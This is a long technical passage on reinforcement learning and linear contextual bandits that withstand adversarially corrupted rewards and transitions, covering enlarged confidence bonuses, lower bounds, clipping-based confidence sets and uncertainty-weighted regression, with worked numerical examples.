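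In the earlier example, false records lowered the estimated probability of reaching a good state from 0.8 to 0.6, which made the better of two actions look worse. With 100 visits, this takes 20 false records. Values are at most 1, so an extra term of 20/100 = 0.2 brings the estimate back to 0.8.

The recursion also helps the learner recover from corruption of rewards many steps away. Suppose that in a combination lock with H = 10 and an exit worth 0.5, the adversary hides the final reward the first ten times the learner opens the lock. With c̄ = 10, the final pair's corruption term after these visits is 1,000/10 = 100, so its bonus is capped at 10. The Bellman update carries this bonus back along the row. The correct action's index in the first state therefore stays at or above its true value of 1, and the learner keeps returning to the lock until it has seen the true reward often enough.

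### What the larger bonus costs

On clean data, the regret of an episode is at most the sum of the bonuses along its path, up to a constant factor and smaller terms. The same bound holds here if C ≤ c̄, except in corrupted episodes, where the learner acts in a different MDP. The policies it uses in those episodes each lose at most H on the nominal MDP, so they add at most CH to the total regret.

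What is left is to add up the corruption terms. The n-th visit to a pair contributes c̄H²/n, so N visits contribute about c̄H² ln N, and all SA pairs together at most about c̄H² · SA · ln T. Lykouris and colleagues state the full bound as

Regret ≲ poly(H) · [ min{√(SAT), GapComplexity} + S²A ln T + c̄SA ln T ],

where poly(H) is a power of the horizon and the minimum hides logarithms.

The dependence on c̄ is additive because the corruption term shrinks like 1/N. If we ignore powers of H, the random-error terms over a pair's first 1,000 visits add up to about 63, and the corruption terms to about 7.5c̄. After 100,000 visits, the first sum is ten times as large, about 630, but the second has grown by only 60%, to about 12c̄. If the corruption term shrank like 1/√N instead, its sum would grow with √T and the dependence would be multiplicative.

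The gap complexity comes from truncating the same sum. Once the bonuses are small compared with an action's gap, the learner no longer takes that action by mistake, so later visits add nothing. The terms 1/√n up to n = 1/gap² add up to about 2/gap, however long the run is.

The term S²A ln T would appear even without corruption, because the learner plans with V̄, which depends on the same data as p̂, rather than with the fixed function V⋆. Using a technique of Azar and colleagues, the proof splits the error of p̂ · V̄ into the error for V⋆, which the bonus covers, and the error for the difference V̄ − V⋆. The second part is at most of order S/N, up to powers of H, plus a fraction 1/H of the expected difference at the next step. Summing S/N over the visits to all SA pairs gives S²A ln T. The fractions compound over the episode, but they increase the bound by a factor of at most (1 + 1/H)ᴴ,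 which is less than e.

### How much of the loss is unavoidable

No learner can avoid a loss of order CH. Lykouris and colleagues show this with a sequence of H separate bandits, one for each step of the episode, where the action doesn't affect the next state. In each of the first C episodes, the adversary finds the action the learner is least likely to take at each step and sets the reward of every other action to 0. If the remaining action has reward 1, the best policy for that episode gets a total reward of H, while the learner gets at most H/A on average.

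That version counts regret against the MDP in effect in each episode. For regret on the nominal MDP, an argument like the one by Gupta and colleagues for bandits works at every step of the episode. Suppose one action at each step has reward 1 and the others have reward 0, and let the adversary set all rewards to 0 in the first C episodes. During these episodes the learner finds out nothing about which actions are rewarded, even if it knows which episodes are corrupted. If the rewarded actions are chosen uniformly at random, the learner misses each of them with probability 1 − 1/A, so its expected regret over these episodes is (1 − 1/A) · CH. With A = 5, H = 10 and C = 10, this is 80 out of a possible 100.

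This lower bound contains neither S nor A (apart from the factor 1 − 1/A), whereas the enlarged bonus costs c̄SA. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *On Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Corruptions and applications to block MDP*, explain the difference with a strong adversary that decides after each action whether to falsify the reward and the next state. Their argument is easiest to follow in a bandit with A arms and K ≥ 2CA rounds:

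- If the learner pulls every arm at least C times, it has made about CA pulls of inferior arms, which costs regret of order CA.
- If it pulls some arm fewer than C times, the adversary can falsify every reward from that arm. The learner then cannot tell whether the arm is the best one, and if it is, the regret is of order K.

In either case the regret is at least of order CA. Zhengguang Zhang (2021) gives the version for MDPs in lecture slides on the paper, which have the same title. For K ≥ 2CSA episodes, there is always a problem on which the regret is at least of order CSA. With S = 20, A = 5 and C = 10, the regret is at least of order 1,000 over 2,000 or more episodes.

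Wu and colleagues also give an algorithm that achieves this rate for a known C, called CR-MVP (Corruption Robust Monotonic Value Propagation). It is again optimistic value iteration with an enlarged bonus, and its regret is of order

√(SAK) + S²A + CSA,

up to logarithms. The rewards of an episode add up to at most 1, and the horizon enters only through logarithms, which improves on the power of H in the bound of Lykouris and colleagues.

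The bonus has a slightly different form because this adversary, as Zhang explains, changes what the learner observes but not the true state. The learner may therefore record a visit to a state it was never in, and its visit counts can be off by up to C. For a pair with n recorded visits, the main corruption term is 2 · min{2C/|n − C|, 1}, which allows for up to C of those visits being false. The random-error terms also have n − C in place of n. They depend on the observed variance of the next state's value, which false records also distort, so they include a further correction of order √C/|n − C|.

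The definition of C is somewhat ambiguous. The slides for *On Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Corruption and Its Application to Block MDP* (2021) define it as the number of corrupted time steps, but the published abstract refers to corrupted episodes. A fully corrupted episode contains H corrupted steps, so the two counts can differ by a factor of H.

### Choosing the tolerance

The bound contains c̄ and not C, so the learner pays for the tolerance whether or not anyone attacks. The formula for the two-arm problem shows by how much. These limits hold for every level of corruption up to c̄, including none:

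| Tolerance c̄ | Most pulls of the worse arm | Most regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 690 | 280 |
| 10 | 790 | 320 |
| 110 | 1,600 | 640 |
| 707 | 5,500 | 2,200 |
| 10,000 | 56,000 | 22,500 |

A designer who cares only about the worst case can choose a fairly large tolerance c̄. If S = 20, A = 5 and T = 1,000,000, the worst-case regret on clean data is √(SAT) = 10,000, ignoring powers of H and logarithms, and each unit of tolerance adds SA = 100. A tolerance of 100 episodes therefore adds 10,000, which leaves the rate unchanged. Lykouris and colleagues point out that, in general, c̄ can be as large as √(T/(SA)) without changing the rate. With that choice, this simple method does at least as well in the worst case as their layered algorithm, which does not need to know C but whose regret grows like C√T.

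Learning can be much slower even when the rate is unchanged. With H = 10 and δ = 0.01, the ordinary bonus falls below its cap of 10 after about 350 visits to a pair. Until then, the pair's index is at least as high as any possible value, so data about the pair don't affect the learner's choices. With c̄ = 100, the enlarged bonus takes about 1,800 visits to fall below the cap. For 100 pairs, that adds up to 180,000 steps, nearly a fifth of the run.

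On easy problems, where the gaps are large, regret on clean data grows only with log T, but a tolerance of √(T/(SA)) adds a term that grows with √T. For the two arms, this rule gives c̄ = √(1,000,000/2) ≈ 707 and raises the bound on regret from 280 to 2,200. In a run a hundred times as long, the bound is about 370 without any tolerance and about 16,600 with the tolerance from the rule. To keep the gap-dependent rate, c̄ can be at most of order ln T, which is about 14 for a million steps. A tolerance of that order does not cover corruption that grows as a positive power of T.

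Part of this added regret is unavoidable. Wang and colleagues adapt an earlier theorem to show that a strong adversary can mislead a learner with total corruption only on the order of the learner's regret on clean data. A learner that withstands corruption of c̄ must therefore have regret of at least order c̄ when nobody attacks.

Randomisation can avoid this problem against a weak adversary. For a known C, Lykouris and colleagues need only two of the parallel eliminating learners from their bandit paper. In each round, the slow learner runs with probability 1/C, and the fast learner runs otherwise. With probability 1 − δ, the slow learner receives at most ln(1/δ) + 3 units of corruption, which is 7.6 for δ = 0.01, so its confidence intervals need only a small extra term. When it eliminates an arm, the fast learner drops that arm too. On clean data the regret is of the same order as for UCB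 and doesn't grow with C, but under corruption C still multiplies the gap-dependent regret.

Setting the tolerance c̄ too low is more dangerous than setting it too high. If C exceeds c̄, the inequality Q̄ ≥ Q⋆ can fail, and the regret bound no longer holds, however small the excess. In the two-arm problem with c̄ = 110, the method tolerates more corruption than the proof guarantees. An adversary that keeps setting the better arm's reward to 0 has to falsify about 440 rewards, with a total corruption of about 400, before the learner stays with the worse arm for nearly all of the run and the regret returns to about 400,000.

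Wei and colleagues show that the regret of a variant of UCBVI after t episodes is at most of order √(SAt) + S²A + SAθ, up to powers of H and logarithms. This bound holds for every t until the total corruption exceeds the tolerance θ, and the learner gets no signal when that happens.

Their measure of corruption, Cᵃ, also affects the choice of tolerance, because it adds up the sizes of the corruptions instead of counting corrupted episodes. If a sensor misreports every reward by one ten-thousandth of its range over 100,000 episodes, every episode is corrupted. A tolerance measured in episodes would have to be 100,000, which is too large to be useful, but Cᵃ is only 10. If an adversary instead rewrites a few episodes completely, counting episodes is simpler and loses little.

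As Wei and colleagues note, designers rarely know the total corruption in advance. One exception is when the errors come from a part of the system that the designers built themselves. Wu and colleagues apply CR-MVP to block MDPs, in which the learner sees only a rich observation, such as an image, and has to work out which of a few hidden states produced it. A decoding function that picks the wrong state with probability ε has the same effect as an adversary that swaps states, so over K episodes the corruption is about C = εHK steps, up to a logarithmic factor. An existing algorithm can learn such a decoder in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε. Apart from factors that do not depend on K or ε, the total regret is then of order

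1/ε + εK + √K,

and ε = 1/√K makes all three terms equal to √K. For a million episodes with H = 10, this means an error rate of 0.1% and a tolerance of about 10,000 false steps.

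## Why a larger bonus is not enough with linear features

A learner with linear features fits the same d numbers to all its data, so a false record about one action also changes its estimates for others. A designer can enlarge the bonus to cover the error, but this hurts performance much more than in the tabular case. In one example by Wei and colleagues, even an arbitrarily large bonus does not help.

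### How one false record spreads

The least-squares estimate is ŵ = Λ⁻¹ Σ φᵢyᵢ, where yᵢ is the outcome of record i (the reward plus, in an MDP, the estimated value of the next state). If an adversary changes yᵢ by 1, the estimate for a pair with features φ changes by φᵀΛ⁻¹φᵢ. In the tabular case, the change is 1/(N + λ) for the pair in record i and zero for all others, but with general features it is rarely zero.

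As before, d = 2, λ = 1 and the learner has 99 observations with features (1, 0). It now tries an action with features (0.71, 0.71), and the adversary lowers the reward by 1. The estimate for that action falls by 0.34. The estimate for (1, 0) falls by only 0.005, but the estimate for (0, 1), which the learner has never tried, falls by 0.47. The 99 observations already give a good estimate of the first feature's effect, so the regression attributes the missing reward almost entirely to the second feature.

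Lykouris and colleagues bound the total damage. Feature vectors have length at most 1, so one record that is off by 1 can move the estimate at φ by at most ‖Λ⁻¹φ‖, the ordinary length of the vector Λ⁻¹φ. C corrupted episodes contain at most CH false records. The proof allows an error of 2H in the next state's value and 2 in the reward for each record, which comes to at most 4CH²‖Λ⁻¹φ‖ in total. With a tolerance of c̄ episodes, the enlarged bonus is

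b(x,a) = min{ H, βdH √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) + 4H²c̄ ‖Λ⁻¹φ‖ },

where β grows only like the square root of a logarithm. If every pair has its own coordinate, ‖Λ⁻¹φ‖ is 1/(N + λ), and the second term is the tabular correction c̄H²/N up to a constant.

The first term has a factor d because regression, unlike the observed frequencies in the tabular case, can produce negative "probabilities". A higher value at the next step may therefore lower the estimate, so the linear bonus has to cover the error for every value function the algorithm might compute, not only for V⋆. The logarithm of the number of these functions, counted at the accuracy the proof needs, grows like d², and the bonus contains the square root of that logarithm, which gives the factor d.

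### What the linear bonus costs

For feature vectors of length 1 that all point the same way, ‖Λ⁻¹φ‖ is about 1/n after n visits, and its sum over the run grows like ln T, as in the tabular case. Short feature vectors break this pattern. A visit with features of length ε adds only ε² to Λ, so with λ = 1 the norm after n visits is

ε / (1 + nε²),

which stays above ε/2 for the first 1/ε² visits. Over 10,000 rounds in one dimension, the norms add up to about 10 if the features have length 1, but to about 80 if they have length 0.02. Over 1,000,000 rounds, the sum for length 1 is only about 14, while features of length 0.002 give about 800. The worst case thus grows like √T. If d independent directions share the run equally, each contributes about √(T/d), which makes √(dT) in total.

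Lykouris and colleagues prove an upper bound of the same order, apart from powers of H and logarithms. Since λ ≥ 1, ‖Λ⁻¹φ‖ is never larger than √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ). The squares of the latter add up to at most about 2Hd log(1 + T) over the run, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the norms themselves add up to at most √(2HdT log(1 + T)). For C ≤ c̄ the regret is then at most of order

poly(H) · [ d^1.5 √T + c̄ √(dT) ln T ].

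The tolerance now multiplies √T, whereas in the tabular bound it multiplied only SA ln T. With d = 20 and T = 1,000,000, and ignoring H and logarithms, the regret is about 89,000 with zero tolerance, and each unit of tolerance adds about 4,500, compared with 100 in the tabular example with 100 pairs. The two terms of the linear bound are equal at c̄ = d, so a designer who wants to keep the clean rate can tolerate about 20 corrupted episodes here, however long the run. In the tabular case, the tolerance that keeps the clean rate grows with √T.

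Wei and colleagues use a different bonus that reduces this cost. The bound above treats every false record as if its features pointed in the most damaging direction. But the uncertainties of the past records are limited as a group: the sum of φᵢᵀΛ⁻¹φᵢ over all of them is at most d. If record i is off by cᵢ, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a shift of at most

√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) · √d · √(Σ cᵢ²).

With a bonus of this form, a learner that knows Cʳ has regret of order d√T + dCʳ in a linear contextual bandit, where it gets a new set of actions in each round. If the adversary changes C rounds by 1 each, Cʳ is √(CT). For T = 10,000, C = 100 and d = 1, the term dCʳ is 1,000. The earlier bonus gives c̄√(dT) = 10,000, which is the same as losing 1 in every round.

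### A wrong sign that no bonus corrects

The example by Wei and colleagues shows that enlarging the bonus cannot improve on √(CT). It is a contextual bandit with d = 1, which is also a linear MDP with H = 1. The unknown parameter is w⋆ = 1, and action a gives reward a · w⋆ without noise, so the larger action is always better.

1. In the first C rounds, the actions are −1 and 1. The adversary reverses the sign of the parameter, so that −1 pays 1 and 1 pays −1.
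2. In all later rounds, the actions are −ε and ε, and the rewards are true.

A weak adversary can do this, since it reverses both rewards without knowing which action the learner will take. It does not touch the action sets. After the C false rounds and n clean ones, the least-squares estimate is

ŵ = (−C + nε²) / (λ + C + nε²).

The learner's choices don't affect the estimate, because each record enters it as the product of the action and its reward, which is the same for a and −a. The estimate is negative until n exceeds C/ε².

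As long as ŵ is negative, the learner takes the wrong action, −ε. An optimistic learner ranks the actions −ε and ε by −εŵ and εŵ, each plus a bonus. The bonus depends only on Λ and the size of the action, so it is the same for both, and the index of −ε is higher by 2ε|ŵ|. A larger bonus therefore doesn't change the choice, and neither does knowing C exactly.

With T = 10,000, C = 100 and ε = 0.1, the learner would need 10,000 clean rounds to correct the sign of its estimate, but the run has only 9,900. The estimate is about −0.99 after the false rounds, −0.33 after 5,000 clean ones, and −0.005 just before the last round. The learner has no preference in the first round. It loses 2 in each of the other 99 false rounds (198 in total) and 0.2 in each clean round (1,980 in total). The regret is therefore 2,178, although the adversary falsified only 1% of the rewards, each by 2.

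The choice of ε involves a trade-off for whoever wants to do the most harm. A larger ε lets the learner correct its estimate sooner, and a smaller ε makes each mistake cheaper. For T = 10,000 and C = 100:

| ε | Clean rounds with the wrong action | Total regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 398 |
| 0.5 | 400 | 598 |
| 0.2 | 2,500 | 1,198 |
| 0.1 | 9,900 | 2,178 |
| 0.05 | 9,900 | 1,188 |
| 0.01 | 9,900 | 396 |

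In general the regret is of order C + min{C/ε, εT}. Both terms in the minimum equal √(CT) when ε = √(C/T). In a run a hundred times as long with the same 100 false rewards, this value of ε would be 0.01 and the regret about 20,200.

The optimism proof still works in this example. If the interval is wide enough, it contains w⋆ = 1, and the index of the better action is at least its true value. But the worse action has an even higher index. In a bandit with separate arms, each pull of the wrong arm shrinks only that arm's bonus, so the other arm soon has the higher index. Here, pulling −ε or ε gives information about the same unknown number, so either pull shrinks both bonuses equally.

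So the error is in the interval's centre, and changing the width cannot correct it. One false record with an action of size 1 has as much weight in the regression as 1/ε² = 100 true records with actions of size 0.1. The true records still contain enough information to learn w⋆. A learner that discarded the first 100 records would have the right sign after one clean round. Even if the rewards had noise of variance 1, the 9,900 clean records alone would give an estimate of w⋆ with a standard error of about 0.1.

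### When the actions stay the same

The example depends on the action set changing. Once the actions have shrunk to ±ε, the learner can't go back to ±1 and measure again. In a linear bandit with a fixed, finite set of actions it can, and there Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, obtain an additive bound against a strong adversary. Their algorithm, robust phased elimination, works in epochs:

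1. From the actions still in play, the learner chooses a small subset and decides how often to play each one, so that the resulting data will leave little uncertainty about any remaining action. The subset has at most m₀ = 4d(log log d + 18) actions.
2. It plays every action in the subset at least a minimum number of times, which is about 1/m₀ of the epoch's nominal length m.
3. It averages the rewards of each action and fits the parameters to these averages, using data from the current epoch only.
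4. It drops each action whose estimated reward is too far below the best. The threshold includes a term for random error and a term proportional to C/m for corruption.
5. It doubles m and starts again.

The minimum number of plays prevents a few false rewards from dominating an action's average. Because each epoch starts with fresh data and is twice as long as the last, the largest error that a total corruption of C can cause halves every time. For a known C and k actions, the regret is of order

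√(dT log(k/δ)) + d^1.5 C log T,

ignoring smaller logarithmic factors. Bogunovic and colleagues also prove that a loss of order dC is unavoidable against this adversary, so their corruption term is too large by at most √d and logarithms. Wei and colleagues later showed that if the best action leads by a gap Δ, the first term can be replaced by one of order d²/Δ, again up to logarithms.

The constants are large. With d = 10 and C = 100, the corruption part of the elimination threshold starts at about 1,800 and halves with each epoch. True rewards differ by at most 2, so on clean data the learner can't drop even the worst action until the end of the eleventh epoch, after more than 1.5 million rounds.

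A version of the algorithm that does not need to know the total corruption C adds a term of order C² to the regret, so its guarantee is useful only while C is below about √T, where T is the number of rounds. *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* (2021) describes an attack that succeeds against this version with total corruption of order T^(4/5), up to logarithms. The guarantee does not cover that much corruption, even though it shrinks toward zero as a fraction of T as T grows.

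Changing action sets are not always harmful either. Bogunovic and colleagues also study contextual problems whose action sets vary enough to keep providing information about every direction. In these problems, a greedy learner, which always takes the action with the highest estimated reward and adds no bonus, has a nearly optimal additive corruption term without knowing C. The counterexample lacks this variety because its later actions are all tiny.

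### Additive bounds through clipping

The lower bound of √(CT) applies only to learners whose confidence set is centred on the least-squares estimate. Wei and colleagues show that a learner with a different kind of confidence set can achieve additive regret even when the action sets change. They adapt two algorithms, VOFUL for linear contextual bandits and VARLin for linear MDPs, from earlier work on reducing regret when rewards have little noise.

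Robust VOFUL does not compute a central estimate. It keeps every parameter vector w that passes a large family of tests, one for each direction ξ and each scale ℓ = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on:

| Σ clip(φᵢ·ξ) · (φᵢ·w − rᵢ) | ≤ 200 ℓ · ( √(dT log(dT/δ)) + C ).

Here clip limits a number to the range from −ℓ to ℓ. A false record can therefore shift the sum by at most ℓ times the size of the falsification, however long its feature vector is, so the true parameters pass every test with high probability. The learner then takes the action that looks best under the most optimistic w that passes.

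In the counterexample, clipping removes the advantage of the early records. This calculation leaves out the constant 200 and the allowance for noise. The wrong parameter w = −1 fits the 100 false records perfectly, but each clean record differs from its prediction by 2ε = 0.2. At a scale ℓ below 0.1, each clean record therefore adds 0.2ℓ to the sum. The total corruption is 200, so the limit is 200ℓ, and w = −1 is ruled out after about 1,000 clean rounds instead of 10,000. The learner loses 0.2 in each of these rounds, for a total of about 200. For a general ε, ruling out w = −1 takes about C/ε rounds at a loss of 2ε each, so the total loss is about 2C and no longer depends on ε or T.

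The full bound for contextual bandits is of order d^4.5 √T + d⁴C, with another factor of H for linear MDPs. It is mainly a proof that additive regret is possible. For d = 10, the first term exceeds T until the run is longer than a billion rounds. Ignoring logarithms and constants, the bound improves on d√T + d√(CT) only if C is above d⁷, which is ten million for d = 10. The algorithm is also computationally inefficient, because it has to search for the most optimistic w among those that pass the tests in every direction. A regression that gives less weight to observations from uncertain directions limits the influence of single records in a similar way, and it takes about as long to compute as ordinary least squares.

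## Giving uncertain observations less weight

A false record does the most damage when it comes from a direction in which the learner has little other data. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) therefore gives records from such directions less weight in the regression. Its algorithm, CW-OFUL ("confidence-weighted OFUL"), otherwise works like OFUL, the standard optimistic algorithm for linear bandits. CW-OFUL's regret is of order d√T + dC when C is known, even if the action sets change and the adversary is strong.

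### The weighted regression

Let uₜ = √(φₜᵀΛₜ⁻¹φₜ) be the learner's uncertainty about the action it takes in round t, before it sees the reward. The record of that round gets the weight

ωₜ = min{1, α/uₜ},

where α is a threshold that the designer chooses. Records with an uncertainty below α count fully, and the weight of the others falls in proportion to their uncertainty. The weights also enter the matrix, which becomes Λₜ = λI + Σ ωᵢφᵢφᵢᵀ. The estimate ŵ minimises

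λ|w|² + Σ ωᵢ (φᵢ·w − rᵢ)²,

and the learner takes the action with the largest φ·ŵ + β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), where β is the radius of the confidence set. With a very large α, every weight is 1 and the algorithm is ordinary OFUL.

Suppose Λ is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, as in the earlier two-dimensional example, and the adversary lowers the reward of an action with features (0.71, 0.71) by 1. This lowers the estimate for (0, 1) by 0.47 in the unweighted regression. In the weighted regression with α = 0.1, the record gets a weight of 0.14 because the uncertainty about the action is 0.71, and the estimate falls by only 0.09.

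The weight depends on the features, not the reward, so the algorithm doesn't check whether a record is false. A false reward from a well-explored direction gets full weight, but the many other records in that direction limit its effect.

### Why the radius no longer grows with C

The confidence set has to be wide enough for the random errors, the regularisation and the corruption. The weights do not increase the random part, because multiplying a record by √ωᵢ ≤ 1 makes neither its features longer nor its noise larger. The corruption part is the length of Σ ωᵢφᵢcᵢ, measured in the norm of Λ⁻¹, where cᵢ is the change to the reward in round i. He and colleagues bound it in three steps:

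1. By the triangle inequality, it is at most the sum of |cᵢ| · ωᵢ · √(φᵢᵀΛ⁻¹φᵢ) over all records.
2. Λ only grows as data come in, so the square root is at most uᵢ, its value when the learner took the action.
3. The weight was chosen so that ωᵢuᵢ ≤ α. Each record therefore adds at most α|cᵢ|, and all of them together at most αC.

For noise of scale 1, and ignoring logarithms and the regularisation, the radius is then √d + αC. Setting α = √d/C makes it 2√d for any C. Without weights, the only general limit on uᵢ is 1/√λ, so for λ = 1 the radius has to be √d + C. With d = 20 and C = 100, the radius is about 104 without weights and about 9 with them.

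Weighted regression alone is not enough. *Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Zhao, Zhou and Gu, 2021) also uses it, but bases its weights on the variance of the reward noise, not the learner's uncertainty. Its confidence radius still contains a term C√d, and its regret is of order dC√T when C is known.

### Two kinds of rounds

If the confidence set contains the true parameters, the regret of round t is at most 2βuₜ, so it is enough to bound the sum of the uncertainties uₜ. The proof does this separately for rounds with full weight and rounds with reduced weight.

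In rounds with full weight, the sum of squared uncertainties has the usual bound of order d log T. The uncertainties therefore sum to at most order √(dT), and multiplying by a radius of order √d gives d√T.

In rounds with reduced weight, ωₜuₜ = α, so uₜ = ωₜuₜ²/α. The sum of ωₜuₜ² is again at most of order d log T, because it is the same sum with the rescaled features √ωₜφₜ. Ignoring the logarithm, the uncertainties in these rounds therefore add up to at most order d/α, regardless of the length of the run. Multiplying this by the radius gives √d · d/α = dC.

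With d = 20 and T = 1,000,000, again ignoring logarithms, the first term is 20,000 and each unit of corruption adds 20, so the two terms are equal at C = √T = 1,000. Robust VOFUL, the clipping method of Wei and colleagues, also has an additive bound, but each unit of corruption adds d⁴ = 160,000.

Both terms are necessary. Regret of order d√T is unavoidable even on clean data. Bogunovic and colleagues proved a lower bound of order dC that holds even if the learner knows C, and even for a bandit with d separate arms.

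If the best action in each round leads by at least Δ, He and colleagues replace the d√T term in the regret bound with d²/Δ. A round then adds no regret once 2βuₜ is below Δ, so only a limited number of full-weight rounds can add any. For d = 20, Δ = 0.1 and C = 100, the bound is 4,000 + 2,000 = 6,000, compared with d²C/Δ = 400,000 for the method of Zhao and colleagues.

The dependence on d is not always the best possible. If the rewards are off by at most a small amount m in every round, then C = mT and the corruption term is dmT. Other algorithms achieve √d · mT, which is a tenth as large when d = 100. He and colleagues left open whether one algorithm can have both guarantees.

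### The reversed sign again

In the one-dimensional example that no bonus corrects, the adversary reverses the rewards for the first 100 rounds, in which the actions are ±1. The next 9,900 rounds have uncorrupted rewards and actions of ±0.1. Ordinary regression never recovers the right sign, and its regret is 2,178.

Now set α = 1/C = 0.01 and λ = 1. Here Λ is a single number, and the uncertainty about an action of size a is a/√Λ. The record of that action therefore gets the weight 0.01 · √Λ/a, as long as this is below 1.

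1. The first false record has a weight of only 0.01. Each record adds 0.01 · √Λ to Λ, which means that √Λ grows by about 0.005 per round. After 100 false rounds √Λ is about 1.5 and Λ about 2.25. The false records together have a weight of 1.25, instead of 100, and the estimate is −0.55.
2. In the clean rounds the weight starts at 0.15. Each record adds 0.001 · √Λ to Λ, and √Λ grows by about 0.0005 per round.
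3. The sign changes when the clean records have also added 1.25 to Λ. Then Λ is about 3.5 and √Λ about 1.87, which takes (1.87 − 1.5)/0.0005 ≈ 740 rounds. Running the update exactly gives 741.

The learner loses 198 in the false rounds, as before, and 148 in the 741 clean rounds (0.2 in each), for a total of 346.

This choice of α counts each false reward as one unit of corruption. Since the adversary changes each by 2, the total by size is 200, and the corresponding α = 0.005 gives about 830 clean rounds. The exact value matters little here, unless it is much too large:

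| α | Combined weight of the 100 false records | Clean rounds with the wrong action | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no reduction) | 100 | 9,900 | 2,178 |
| 0.1 | 34 | 3,450 | 890 |
| 0.01 | 1.25 | 741 | 346 |
| 0.001 | 0.10 | 955 | 389 |

With α = 1/C, the false records have a combined weight of about 1.25 for any large C. If the later actions have size ε, the learner needs about 0.74 · C/ε clean rounds to outweigh the false records. It loses 2ε in each, for a total of about 1.5C, regardless of ε or T. When ε is below about 1/C, the clean records have full weight, so the learner needs 1.25/ε² rounds and loses at most about 2.2√T. These two losses correspond to the two terms of the bound. In a run of 1,000,000 rounds with C = 100 and ε = 0.01, ordinary regression has a regret of about 20,200, and weighted regression about 450.

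### Nonlinear functions

*Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to rewards that are not linear in known features. The learner uses weighted least squares to fit a function from a class of candidates, such as neural networks of a given shape. It needs a new measure of uncertainty, because there is no matrix Λ.

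Their measure compares the fitted function with the other candidates that the data have not ruled out. For a new observation, it is the largest value of

(disagreement on the new observation) / √(λ + weighted sum of squared disagreements on past observations)

over these candidates. The uncertainty is large if some candidate nearly agrees with the fitted function on all past data but predicts something very different now. For linear functions, this gives back the earlier norm, apart from details of the regularisation. The weight is again min{1, α/uncertainty}.

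The dimension d also needs a replacement. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of observations in which each one could still bring news: two candidates can be close on all earlier observations and yet differ noticeably on this one. In a table with one free value per cell, each cell can bring news once, so the dimension is the number of cells. For linear functions of d features it is about d, and for quadratic functions about d². If N is the number of functions it takes to approximate the whole class closely, the regret is of order

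√(T · dim · log N) + C · dim,

where dim is the eluder dimension. In the linear case log N is about d, and the bound is d√T + dC again. For quadratic functions of ten features, each unit of corruption adds about 100 instead of 10.

In the linear case, the reduced-weight rounds were easy to add up because a feature vector multiplied by √ω is a shorter feature vector. A nonlinear class need not contain scaled copies of its functions, so the usual bound on the sum of uncertainties does not cover the weighted sum. Ye and colleagues therefore control the weights explicitly by sorting the observations into groups by uncertainty. Within a group, the weights are about the same size and nearly cancel, and the number of groups is only logarithmic in T.

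### Weights at every step of an MDP

In an episodic MDP, the learner runs one such regression for each step h, from the last step back to the first. Each regression fits the reward plus the optimistic value of the next state, and weights each record according to its uncertainty at that step. The learner then adds a bonus to the fitted function and caps the result at 1, because Ye and colleagues scale rewards so that the total in an episode is at most 1. The adversary can shift the Bellman update at the visited state-action pairs, but at each step the sizes of these shifts must add up to at most C over the T episodes.

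The regret is of order √(TH · dim · log N) + C · dim, with dim now the sum of the eluder dimensions of all H steps. For a linear MDP this becomes

√(d³H²T) + dHC.

The first term is the rate of LSVI-UCB on clean data. The enlarged bonus of Lykouris and colleagues gave a regret bound with a corruption term of c̄√(dT). With d = 20 and T = 1,000,000, and ignoring powers of H and logarithms, each unit of corruption tolerated adds about 4,500 to that bound and 20 to this one, although the two papers measure corruption differently.

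Planning over several steps adds another difficulty because, as in the linear case, the proof must cover every value function the algorithm might compute, including its bonus. The natural bonus is the solution of an optimisation over all past observations, and there can be far too many different bonuses for the proof to cover. For some function classes, Ye and colleagues limit the number of bonuses through an "effective dimension". For others, the algorithm computes the bonus from a small subset of representative observations.

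Wei and colleagues earlier studied nonlinear MDPs. Their algorithm can have regret that grows like √(CT) in the worst case, and it relies on a planning step that nobody knows how to compute efficiently in general. But it covers a broader range of problems, so the weighted method does not replace it entirely.

### Learning the transition model

A model-based learner estimates the transition probabilities and plans with them. *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2024) applies the weights to maximum likelihood estimation, which picks the model that gives the observed transitions the highest probability. The paper assumes that the rewards are known and only transitions are corrupted.

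CR-OMLE multiplies each transition's log-likelihood by a weight that is smaller for more uncertain transitions. A transition is uncertain if two plausible models agree on the past data but predict very different next-state distributions for it. The learner keeps all models whose weighted log-likelihood is close to the maximum, then follows the best policy for whichever of these models predicts the highest value.

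In least squares, a false record adds an error term equal to the amount of corruption times a difference between predictions, so the weight can cancel that difference directly. But the log-likelihood contains the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, which can be very large if a model gives an observed transition a probability near zero. The proof therefore assumes that no candidate's probabilities differ from the true ones by more than a factor of B.

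The measure of corruption is also a ratio. At each step, it is the largest relative change in the probability of any possible next state, summed over the episodes. Raising a probability from 0.01 to 0.02 counts as 1, while raising one from 0.50 to 0.51 counts as only 0.02 if there is one other possible next state, although both changes shift the same amount of probability. The adversary may not send the learner to a state it could not have reached under the true transitions.

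For linear MDPs with d features, the corruption term of the regret is of order CHd. Ye and colleagues also prove that this order is unavoidable. For d ≥ 2, H ≥ 3 and enough episodes (of order dCH + H²), every learner has an expected regret of at least

(H − 2)(d − 1)C / 64

on some problem, even if it knows C. With H = 10, d = 20 and C = 100, the lower bound is about 238, while CHd is 20,000. The two grow in the same way, but the constants leave a wide gap.

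CR-OMLE is mainly a theoretical algorithm because it has to search through all candidate models in every episode. For practical use, the paper suggests training several models from different random starting points and estimating uncertainty from the variance of their predictions, but it leaves such an algorithm to future work.

### Heavy-tailed noise and changing rewards

The analysis of CW-OFUL assumes that very large random errors are extremely rare. *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (Tani and Futami, 2026) drops this assumption. It requires only that the average of |noise|ᵖ is finite for some p between 1 and 2, so the variance may be infinite if p < 2.

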